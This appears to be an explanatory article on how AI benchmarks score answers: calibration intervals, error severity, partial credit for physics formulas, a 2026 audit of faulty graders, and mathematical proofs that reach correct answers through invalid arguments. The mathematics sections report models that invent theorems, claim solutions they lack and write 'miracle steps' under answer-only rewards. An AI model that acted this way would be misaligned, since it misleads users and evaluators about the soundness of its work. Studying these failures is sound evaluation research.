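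The model gives an interval that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. Well-calibrated 99% intervals would contain the answer 99 times in 100, but on average the model's did so about 65 times. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer on 63% of questions when prompted for 90% intervals and on 64% when prompted for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it had access to only some of the possibilities it has inferred, so its intervals stop widening. This hypothesis fits the plateau, but they did not observe this limit directly.

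Coverage alone is a poor score, because an absurdly wide interval always contains the answer. FermiEval therefore uses the Winkler score, for which lower is better:

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the true answer.

Here α is the share of misses allowed, 0.05 for a 95% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the answer. Suppose the true exponent is 7. An interval from 4 to 6 has a width of 2 and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 40 × 1 = 42. An interval from 3 to 8 is more than twice as wide but contains the answer, so it scores only 5.

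The intervals are fairly easy to correct on average. Epstein and colleagues used a separate set of questions to find how much wider the intervals had to be for the desired share of them to contain the answer, then widened every new interval by that amount. Coverage reached about 99%, and the Winkler score at that level fell by more than half. But because the widening is the same for every question, it doesn't help anyone tell reliable estimates from unreliable ones.

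FermiEval tested small models from 2024 and 2025. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which includes GPT-5.2, found that intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage.

### How serious an error is

An error's size doesn't determine its seriousness, since a tenfold error about jelly beans is harmless but a tenfold error in a drug dose can kill. Many factual errors, such as a wrong name or an invented law, have no numerical size. In the benchmark *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asks 21 open-weight models 10,000 mostly factual questions in fields such as law, history and finance, and rates the seriousness of the errors in each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name gets 1, the wrong year for a major event gets 2, an answer built around a wrong central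 claim gets 3, and an invented court case stated without any sign of doubt gets 4.

Two judge models rated each answer, and a third also rated it if their ratings differed by more than a point. Three people also rated 519 of the answers, from 15 of the models.

Wang summarises each model's errors with a slope borrowed from seismology, where small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones. The slope, b, describes how fast errors become rarer as severity rises. With each extra point on the severity scale, the number of errors at least that severe falls to a tenth if b is 1, and to about a third if b is 0.5. A lower b therefore means that a larger share of a model's errors are severe.

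Using the judge models' ratings, Wang found that 31 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. Wang attributes a higher count of 85 to human consensus, but that count is harder to rely on because the human study covered only about 35 answers per model.

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both gave wrong or imprecise answers to about 58.6% of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors were much worse. Wang's counts of errors per million questions show something else:

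| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at four of these levels and almost the same number at the other. The slopes are misleading because the fitting procedure sets a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, the fit started at 0.5 for DeepSeek and at 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. Measured from 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.534, which reverses the order. The starting point also affects whether larger models appear to have worse errors. The correlation between model size and slope was −0.56 with separate starting points and +0.84 with a common start at 1.5.

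The evidence supports the general claim better than the example. When Wang counted errors rated 3 or higher, 58 pairs of similarly accurate models differed significantly. This count is also easier to interpret than the slope, which can look worse when a model stops making trivial mistakes, even if its severe errors stay the same.

Even the counts depend on judge models that are too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, they caught everything a human rater considered severe, but the human agreed with only 18% of their ratings of 2.5 or higher. Wang is the sole author, and a language model wrote all the questions. The study also provides little evidence about reasoning, because the human raters attributed only 10.7% of errors to it, compared with 35.9% to faulty recall and 21.6% to invention. Wang reports that invention dominates the severe errors, but this is partly a result of the scale, which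 reserves its top two ratings for invented material.

### Whose idea of serious?

Using models to rate severity assumes that they judge it roughly as people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, using Chinese descriptions of photographs. They altered each description to give the wrong age, gender, clothing colour or type of clothing. Twenty-five students and four models then rated the quality of the altered descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing each with either the photograph or a correct description.

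The students considered gender errors the worst, followed by errors in colour, age and type of clothing. All four models also rated gender errors worst, but three of them penalised colour errors only lightly. On average, the students rated descriptions with colour errors 16 points below those with age errors, while GPT-4o rated them about 2 points above. Only Doubao, a model from ByteDance, reproduced the students' order. People don't fully agree either, since participants in an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted rated colour errors worst. The study involved a small group of students and errors that have little to do with reasoning, but it shows that a model can match people on one kind of error and not on another.

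In a larger test, models and people agreed reasonably well on which errors were most serious. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Judge models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where failure would matter most and least. When 25 people did the same for 1,500 questions, their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71. The benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts the question's penalty for a wrong one and deducts 2 points for an unnecessary refusal. If the penalty is 8, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least (8 − 2)/(8 + 1), or two thirds. If the penalty is 3, a chance of one quarter is enough.

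Three of the 20 models tested got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. The severity of their errors explains only part of that gap. A model should decline to answer half of the benchmark's questions, and the highest-scoring of the three declined more of them. Each question also has a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, so a slightly wrong dose and a lethal one lose the same number of points.

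Medicine allows a more concrete definition of severity, but it requires many expert ratings. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, in 100 cases based on real consultations. They judged how much good or harm would come from taking or omitting each action. The AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a rater can find only by knowing what the answer should have included.

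## Physics formulas: partial credit for a nearly correct expression

Many physics questions ask for a formula instead of a number. If the correct tension in a string is 2mg + 4mv²/l, a teacher would probably give some credit for 2mg + 2mv²/l, which has one wrong coefficient. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of marking with a graded score called Expression Edit Distance (EED), which it reports alongside accuracy. Its 500 problems range from high school to Physics Olympiad level, and 178 physics students at Peking University helped write and refine them. Every answer is a single formula in the symbols the question supplies.

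### From a formula to a score

Token edit distance, the score used for sums, compares two strings. EED compares two trees, in five steps:

1. A program takes the model's final answer, written in LaTeX (the notation in which scientists type formulas), and strips out the formatting commands.
2. It converts the answer into an expression that the algebra software SymPy can handle, then simplifies both the answer and the reference. It assumes that every symbol is positive, so that √(x²) becomes x.
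3. It turns each expression into a tree, with a node for every number, variable, function and operation. The formula 2L sin(ωt) has seven nodes: 2, L, the sine, ω, t and two multiplications.
4. It counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one node. Changing 2L sin(ωt) into 2L sin(2ωt) takes one edit, the insertion of a 2.
5. It divides the number of edits by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The result is the relative distance r, here 1/7.

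The score is 100 if r = 0, 60 − 100r if r lies between 0 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. With a reference tree of 15 nodes it works out as follows:

| Edits | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 26.7 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a 15-node reference, the first edit lowers the score by 46.7 points and each later one lowers it by 6.7. The large first drop keeps every wrong answer below 60, so a model can't build up a high score from near misses alone. Because r depends on the size of the reference, the same mistake lowers the score more when the formula is short. With seven nodes, one edit leaves 45.7 points instead of 53.3.

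EED normally counts each node edit separately, but Qiu and colleagues gave a discount for inserting or deleting a whole branch of the tree, because the terms of a physics formula often stand for separate effects. An electric potential, for example, may add up the contributions of an external field, a charge and a dipole. A model that leaves out the dipole term has made one omission, but that omission may count as ten edits without the discount. With the discount, a branch of more than five nodes counts as 5 edits plus 0.6 for each node beyond the fifth, so a ten-node branch counts as 8. If the reference formula has 30 nodes, this raises the score from 26.7 to 33.3. The discount had no significant effect on the ranking of models.

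### What makes an error small

The argument for partial credit is that a nearly correct formula reflects nearly correct physics. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a long expression for a magnetic field. They treat a wrong answer that has a 2 where the reference has a 4 as a minor computational error, and one with an entirely different structure as a fundamental misunderstanding.

Tree distance can give a wrong coefficient the same score as an error that makes the formula physically impossible. The expression tree for kinetic energy, ½mv², has six nodes. The answers ⅓mv² and ½mv³ are each one edit away and score 43.3, although the second has the wrong units and so can't be an energy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that EED treats all nodes equally and ignores units.

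They also located the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 of the problems. Most models had understood the situation and then introduced an equation that didn't hold, such as conservation of angular momentum where a magnetic field exerts a torque. Mistakes in manipulating existing equations made up only 1% to 13% of these reasoning errors, depending on the model. So a wrong coefficient in the final formula may often come from wrong physics, even if one edit would fix it.

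### The 2025 results

The best model in the original study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an accuracy of 36.9% and an EED score of 49.5. A comparison group of 81 physics students, 50 of them at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, attempted eight problems each and averaged 61.9% accuracy and an EED score of 70.4. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the figures still show how partial credit raises the EED score above accuracy.

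A model's EED score is an average over all its answers, with 100 points for each correct answer and some smaller credit for each wrong one. Subtracting the contribution of the correct answers and dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the average credit for a wrong answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (49.5 − 36.9)/0.631, or about 20 points.

| Solver | Accuracy (%) | EED | Average credit for a wrong answer |
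|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61.9 | 70.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 49.5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9 | 37.8 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 12 |
| o1 | 10.7 | 27.5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 15.4 | 9 |

With few exceptions, models that were right more often also gave wrong answers that were closer to the correct expression. This is mild evidence in favour of EED, since random partial credit would show no such trend. It also means that the partial credit mostly repeats what accuracy already shows.

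Qiu and colleagues report that the two scores rank the models almost identically, with no model moving more than one place. That weakens the claim that graded scores reveal something new. If a graded score always gives the same order as accuracy, it can make that order more certain, but it can't identify a model that reasons better than its accuracy suggests.

The detailed results don't quite fit this summary. By the published scores, OpenAI's o1 ranks tenth of 19 on EED but fourteenth on accuracy, and o3-mini at its lowest effort setting ranks twelfth on EED and fifteenth on accuracy. These are the two models whose EED scores might have shown that they often came close to the correct expression. But the table of rank changes shows a difference of only one place for o1 and none for o3-mini, so an error in one of the tables is just as likely.

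### Does partial credit save questions?

The main statistical claim for EED is that it improves "sample efficiency" by 204%, so that 500 questions do the work of about 1,500. Qiu and colleagues resampled each model's results 1,000 times to see how much its two scores varied by chance. They divided each standard deviation by the score itself to get a relative uncertainty, then calculated

efficiency = (relative uncertainty of accuracy / relative uncertainty of EED)².

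The ratio is squared because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the relative uncertainties were 5.38% and 3.47%, which gives an efficiency of 2.4. The average efficiency over 19 models was 3.04, a gain of 204%.

The formula above is weak because it divides by the score. Suppose a grader gave every wrong answer 50 points. Gemini's accuracy of about 37% would become a score of about 68, and the standard deviation would halve. By this formula, the new score would be almost 14 times as efficient as accuracy, although it contains the same information. Qiu and colleagues noticed a milder version of this effect when they raised the starting credit for wrong answers from 60 to 70 and the average efficiency rose from 2.9 to 4.2. They dismissed the increase as an artefact, but some of the gain at 60 has the same cause.

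A fairer test compares how clearly each score separates two models. Dividing the gap between the models' scores by its standard error gives a figure that doesn't change if a grader adds points to every wrong answer. The table gives this figure, calculated from the published standard deviations and treating the two models' scores as independent. The last column shows how many times more questions accuracy would need to separate the models as clearly as EED does.

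| Models compared | Gap in standard errors, accuracy | Gap in standard errors, EED | Equivalent increase in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | × 2.9 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 2.0 | 1.8 | × 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | × 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | × 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.6 | × 1.6 |

EED usually helps, but by much less than a factor of three. Only one pair shows a gain that large, and its gap could easily be due to chance under either score. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both run at high effort, accuracy did slightly better than EED.

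Qiu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a gain from partial credit. On a hard benchmark, partial credit can separate weak models whose accuracies are all close to zero, if the credit falls steadily as problems get further beyond a model's ability. They assume this steady fall but don't demonstrate it.

### A comparison with expert marks

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of EED with experts' marks to test whether it tracks the quality of an answer. Its 520 graduate-level questions are mainly in condensed matter physics, which studies solids and liquids. Answers may be equations, intervals, lists of values or numbers with units, most of which the original EED program can't process. In one example, the program gave full marks to a correct equation and to two wrong ones.

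The new version, the Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED), uses the same scoring formula but prepares each type of answer differently. It moves all the terms of an equation to one side, averages the scores for the items in a list, and converts units before comparing numbers. The three equations in the example scored 100, 52 and 0. The best of 18 models, xAI's Grok 4, had a SEED score of 36.0, and the experts judged 28.9% of its answers correct.

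SEED's scores correlated with the experts' marks at 0.90, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o acting as a judge, 0.51 for a smaller model trained to check answers, and 0.41 for the rules of an older benchmark, OlympiadBench. This shows that SEED was good at recognising correct answers, but the comparison did not test partial credit. The experts marked each answer simply as right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues converted SEED's scores in the same way, counting only 100 as right. An answer that scored 52 was therefore treated the same as one that scored 0.

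Some of the published examples suggest that its partial credit is less reliable:

- **Density of states.** DeepSeek-R1 gave half the correct value for the number of electron states in a two-dimensional gas and scored 49. The expert's comment was that the model didn't understand spin, which doubles the number of states.
- **Lifetime of a particle.** Two models gave a lifetime four times too long and scored 77.5. A third gave one that was only twice too long and scored 55. The scoring formula shouldn't allow any wrong answer more than 60. Since 77.5 is the average of 100 and 55, the program may have scored the two sides of the equation separately.
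- **Liquid in a capacitor.** The question was how far a liquid rises between two charged plates. DeepSeek-V3 gave the standard result in SI units, but the reference used another system of units and the question didn't list the constant ε₀ among the permitted symbols. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking set two energies equal when it should have minimised their total, which made its result twice too large. Both scored 36.5.

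In the capacitor example, SEED gave the same partial credit to a sound derivation in the wrong units and to a real mistake in physics. The few cases here were chosen for illustration, so they can't show how often this happens. To find out, physicists would have to grade a large set of wrong answers on a scale and compare their grades with SEED's.

### When equal formulas look different

Any score of this kind depends on recognising when two formulas are equal. The expressions (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are equal but have different trees. *L2G-SR* (2026), a study of models that search for formulas to fit data, works through this example, in which turning one tree into the other takes nine edits and the expanded form has eleven nodes. EED's formula would give zero for a distance that large, so a correct answer written in the other form would get credit only if the expressions were first simplified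 to the same form.

*L2G-SR* handles the problem by comparing three rewritten versions of each formula, including one with all products multiplied out, and keeping the smallest distance. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, first checks whether two formulas are equivalent and gives full marks if they are. Otherwise, it gives at most half marks, based on how similar the trees and their symbols are. Both also differ from EED in which errors they penalize. *L2G-SR* does not penalize writing x³ for x², because its trees leave out the values of numerical exponents.

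### The 2026 audit

In September 2026, a team led from Yale University showed how badly grading can fail to recognize equal formulas (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). Physicists were reporting that the best models were very capable, but the models still scored low on physics benchmarks. To investigate this discrepancy, the team took text-only questions from six benchmarks and had physicists examine answers that had been marked wrong.

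For PHYBench they used the 100 questions with public solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each, stopping at the first answer with an EED score of 100. It succeeded on 44 questions and failed on 56. For each of the 56, the reviewers examined the attempt with the highest EED score and chose one of three explanations:

- a benchmark error, meaning that the question or the reference answer was faulty;
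- a grader error, here a correct answer that the program had rejected;
- a model error, meaning that the question and reference were sound and the model was wrong.

The reviewers attributed 40 of the 56 failures to the grader, 13 to the benchmark and only 3 to the model. In one of the grader errors, the model had to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top. It answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer is √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the model's answer received an EED score of 0.

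The zero probably came from a failure to parse the answer, since SymPy normally rewrites both expressions in the same form. EED gives 0 whenever an error occurs during conversion, so a formula that can't be parsed gets the same score as one that is far from correct. In one of the benchmark errors, the reference formula for a minimum speed simplifies to zero, which is wrong. Partial credit doesn't help in that case, because it measures how far an answer is from the incorrect reference formula.

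Ansari and colleagues then removed the 13 faulty questions and ran three models on the other 87. A language model judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. The scores below are averages over four attempts (mean@4).

| Model | Before, 100 questions (%) | After, 87 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 46.5 | 89.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 39.5 | 87.6 |
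| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 26.5 | 90.2 |

Removing questions accounts for little of the rise. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had scored zero on all 13 removed questions, dropping them would have raised its score only from 26.5% to 30.5%. Nearly all the rest must come from the change of grader. The size of the rise is also consistent with the reviewers' verdicts. Adding the 40 wrongly rejected answers to the 44 accepted ones gives 84 correct out of 87, or 97%, with up to five attempts. Under the new judge, 95% of the questions had at least one correct answer in four attempts.

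GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first, but the corrected order is weak evidence of which model is best. The gaps between the three models are 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points, while the standard error for a score of 90% on 87 questions is about 3 points if attempts at the same question mostly succeed or fail together. The selection also favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because the reviewers looked for faulty questions only among those it had failed. Any faulty question it passed stayed in the test and could count against the other two.

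The old ranking was more misleading, with 20 points separating models that turn out to be about equally good at these problems. Most of that gap seems to reflect how well the program could read each model's formulas. Errors in absolute scores often leave rankings unchanged, but only if they affect all the models alike, and these errors affected some models more than others.

### How far the audit can be trusted

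Reviewing formulas requires judgement. Two physics PhD students independently reviewed 47 of the 56 PHYBench failures, and the other nine had only one reviewer. The two students agreed on 37 of the 47, and a third review settled the remaining ten. Only two of those ten disagreements were about whether the grader or the model was at fault, while the other eight were about whether the question was sound. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

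A larger limitation is that the reviewers saw only answers the program had rejected, so they couldn't find wrong answers it had accepted. The new judge could also be too lenient. Its scores closely match the reviewers' verdicts, which suggests that this doesn't affect PHYBench much, though both rely on the same unchecked set of accepted answers.

The other benchmarks show that the type of grader matters. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts. The last two columns give GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy before and after correction.

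| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rely on fixed rules to compare answers, and most of their errors came from the grader. UGPhysics backs up its rules with a judge model and had only three such errors. In CMPhysBench, by contrast, SEED's rules did much better than GPT-4o as a judge. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the audit used far stronger judges and SEED handles more kinds of answer than EED. But they suggest that the case for rules over judge models has weakened as the models have improved.

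On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, the reviewers had to derive their own reference solutions because the official ones are secret. With those references and the new judge, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 challenges before any question repairs. Its published score on the full set of 70 was 32.3%. Exactly how much of that difference is grader error can't be determined from the audit, because the official results don't show which answers were rejected.

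The audit also casts doubt on the PHYBench figures from 2025. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5%, lower than the 36.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, although the first score covers only a fifth of the questions. Nobody has re-marked the 2025 answers, so the share of grader errors among them is unknown. If it was large, some of the partial credit went to correct formulas that the grading program had failed to simplify. Stronger models would have had more such formulas, which could help explain why their supposedly wrong answers came closer to the reference. Ansari and colleagues counted only scores of 100 as correct because a rejected correct answer is harder to notice if it still earns some points.

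### What is left for partial credit to measure

GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy is 90.2%, so just under 10% of its attempts are wrong. Even if each wrong answer earned the maximum of almost 60 points, EED would add less than 6 points to the model's score. If wrong answers averaged 20 points, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in 2025, EED would add about 2 points, which is less than the sampling error on 87 questions.

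A score based on distance is also poorly suited to the few remaining failures. GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly in fewer than two of four attempts on only six of the 87 PHYBench questions. In one, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, its formula was equivalent to the reference except that it used the wavelength it had been told to exclude. On an HLE-Physics question, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. The two mistakes are similar, since in both the model did the physics correctly but did not follow the instructions. However, the first answer is close to the reference, while the second is about 0.09 when the correct answer is 192. EED would probably give the first substantial credit and the second none.

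Partial credit could help to compare weaker models, which get more answers wrong, or early versions of a model in training, provided that the grading program first recognises correct answers reliably. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored only 28.2% on CritPt and 38.8% on HLE-Physics, even after correction. Partial credit is less useful for the hardest work in physics. Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics and have not fully solved any of them this way. Open problems have no reference formula, so a grader can't measure how close an answer is to being correct.

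## Mathematical proofs: right answers from invalid arguments

The 2026 physics audit found correct formulas that graders had rejected. A grader that checks only the final answer can also make the opposite error and give full marks to a correct answer based on an invalid argument. These false positives matter most in mathematics, where the argument is often what a question is meant to test.

Suppose a question asks for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive numbers a and b. A model tries the pairs (1, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 9), for which (a + b)/√(ab) is 2, 2.5 and about 3.3. It takes the smallest value, answers C = 2 and scores 1. The answer is correct, but three pairs can't show that no other pair gives a smaller value. A one-line proof expands (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab), with equality when a = b.

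The same method fails on a slightly harder question, which asks for the largest C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. A model that tries only whole numbers will never get a sum below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Setting all three variables to ½ gives 3√2/2, or about 2.12, which is the correct answer. The accuracy of a model that works this way therefore depends on how many questions happen to have their answer at an easily guessed point.

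### Inequalities with a checkable answer

The harder question comes from IneqMath, a benchmark that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) present in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Olympiad inequalities are normally statements to prove, so they have no final answer to check. Sheng and colleagues turned them into two types of question with final answers. In a bound problem, the model finds the best constant, as above. In a relation problem, it sees two expressions and chooses between ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". Olympiad medallists wrote the 200 test problems, 96 on bounds and 104 on relations. The format allows lucky guesses, since always choosing the most common relation would be right on 26% of the relation problems.

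One judge model compares the final answer with the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Four others check the solution, each for a single kind of flaw:

- a general conclusion drawn from a few tried values, which Sheng and colleagues call a toy case;
- a logical gap, meaning a missing or unjustified step;
- a decimal approximation, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs the exact value;
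- a mistake in calculation, which the judge looks for by running the sums as computer code.

A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer and sound steps (%) | Share of correct answers with sound steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
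| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 8 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |

On average, the models' scores fell from 43.0% to 5.0% when the steps also had to be sound. GPT-4o and o3 gave correct answers about equally often, but o3 backed them with sound steps seven times as often. Grok 3 mini had almost twice o3's accuracy, but less than a third of o3's score when sound steps were required. The partial credit in PHYBench hardly changed the order of the models, but requiring sound steps moved o3 from last to first among these five and Grok 3 mini from first to fourth.

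Logical gaps were the most common flaw, appearing in 85.0% of solutions, including those with wrong answers. Toy cases appeared in 59.7% and improper approximations in 26.9%. Calculation errors appeared in 6.8%, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed nearly all of these flaws.

It is less certain how much of the fall reflects bad reasoning. The judges agreed well with human labels on 80 solutions, but those solutions were to problems that experts had set aside as too easy for the test. Requiring a pass on every check also compounds the judges' mistakes. If each of the four step judges wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one check, which is far too few to explain the fall from 71.5% to 6.0%.

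A more serious objection is that the judges see only the written solution, and a model may have worked out a step without writing it down. The prompt asked for rigorous steps, so the omission is a fair reason to reject the text as a proof, but it is weaker evidence about how the model found the answer.

The limit of 10,000 tokens per response also affects some of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of problems correctly in the main test, but in a later experiment on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed every check. o3's overall score rose to about 31% with a higher limit, so the limit doesn't explain its lead.

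### Olympiad proofs in early 2025

Human graders had already found a similar gap. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, tested five models on 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral training, classed each solution as correct, partially correct or incorrect. No model got more than 3.8% of its solutions fully correct. Some of the problems have a definite final answer, which allowed a direct comparison:

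| Model | Correct final answer (%) | Fully correct solution, among those with a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 35.0 | 0 |
| o1 | 30.8 | 12.5 |

The percentages in the last column are probably based on few solutions, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven. The problems date from 2009 to 2023 and are public, so the models may have learned some answers during training. That would raise the number of correct answers without improving the arguments. The evaluators found that models often invented theorems or facts. They also found that models proposed answers without justifying them and treated a few examples as a proof.

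In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) avoided questions the models might have seen before by using the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of its release. Eleven models, some added later, attempted each of the six problems four times. Two experts marked every solution from 0 to 7 against a scheme prepared for that problem, so a perfect total was 42. The best total was 12.6, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, and seven models averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks.

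Most of these problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so the low totals don't measure how often models reach right answers through invalid arguments. But they show that high accuracy on contests marked by answer alone was a poor guide to proof writing. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and they often extended a pattern from small cases to all cases. In one solution to problem 5, by contrast, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues link this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

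### Miracle steps

Later in 2025, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a bad argument can end in a correct answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, they studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Annotators sorted its false positives into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
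| Neglected precondition | dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | writing the correct answer after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case needed | 18 |
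| Irrelevant error | getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A single false positive rate counts all of these flaws, though they differ greatly in seriousness. Many good students forget to check that x isn't 0, and adding the check may take one line, but cancelling the 6s isn't a valid method.

In one example of a miracle step, the model has to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. It tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checks the case n = 1 and presents the pair as the only solution. A grader that compares the result with the reference answer would mark it correct.

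Mang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes remembers an answer it can't derive. To test this, they made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. The difference is consistent with recall but doesn't establish it, because the model might also use features of the question to narrow down the possible answers, and a list of 64 could easily include the correct one.

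They then tested four stronger models on 32 questions. The table counts false positives among each model's correct final answers.

| Model | False positives | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 of 29 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 11 of 26 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48 |

The rates on ordinary questions are probably lower than these. Mang and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and for which all of those correct answers were false positives. The set therefore favours questions whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. The samples are also small, so chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring models in the table, though it is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini.

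False positives distort pass@k more than single-attempt accuracy, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. On AIME 2024, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Qwen3-4B reached the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems. When a judge model also had to accept the reasoning, the figure was 26.7%.

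Training can reduce the problem. Mang and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, based on criteria written for each problem. The stricter pass@1024 rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more opportunities for mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which could have favoured the new training, but a comparison with human labels found no such bias.

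### Olympiad and research proofs in 2026

The leading models now write complete olympiad proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 2026 IMO, whose problems came out after all five had finished training. Each model ran in its developer's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a system that makes a model plan, write and review its work over many rounds. A different model audited every proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

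| Model | Developer's agent (of 42) | AutoFyn (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
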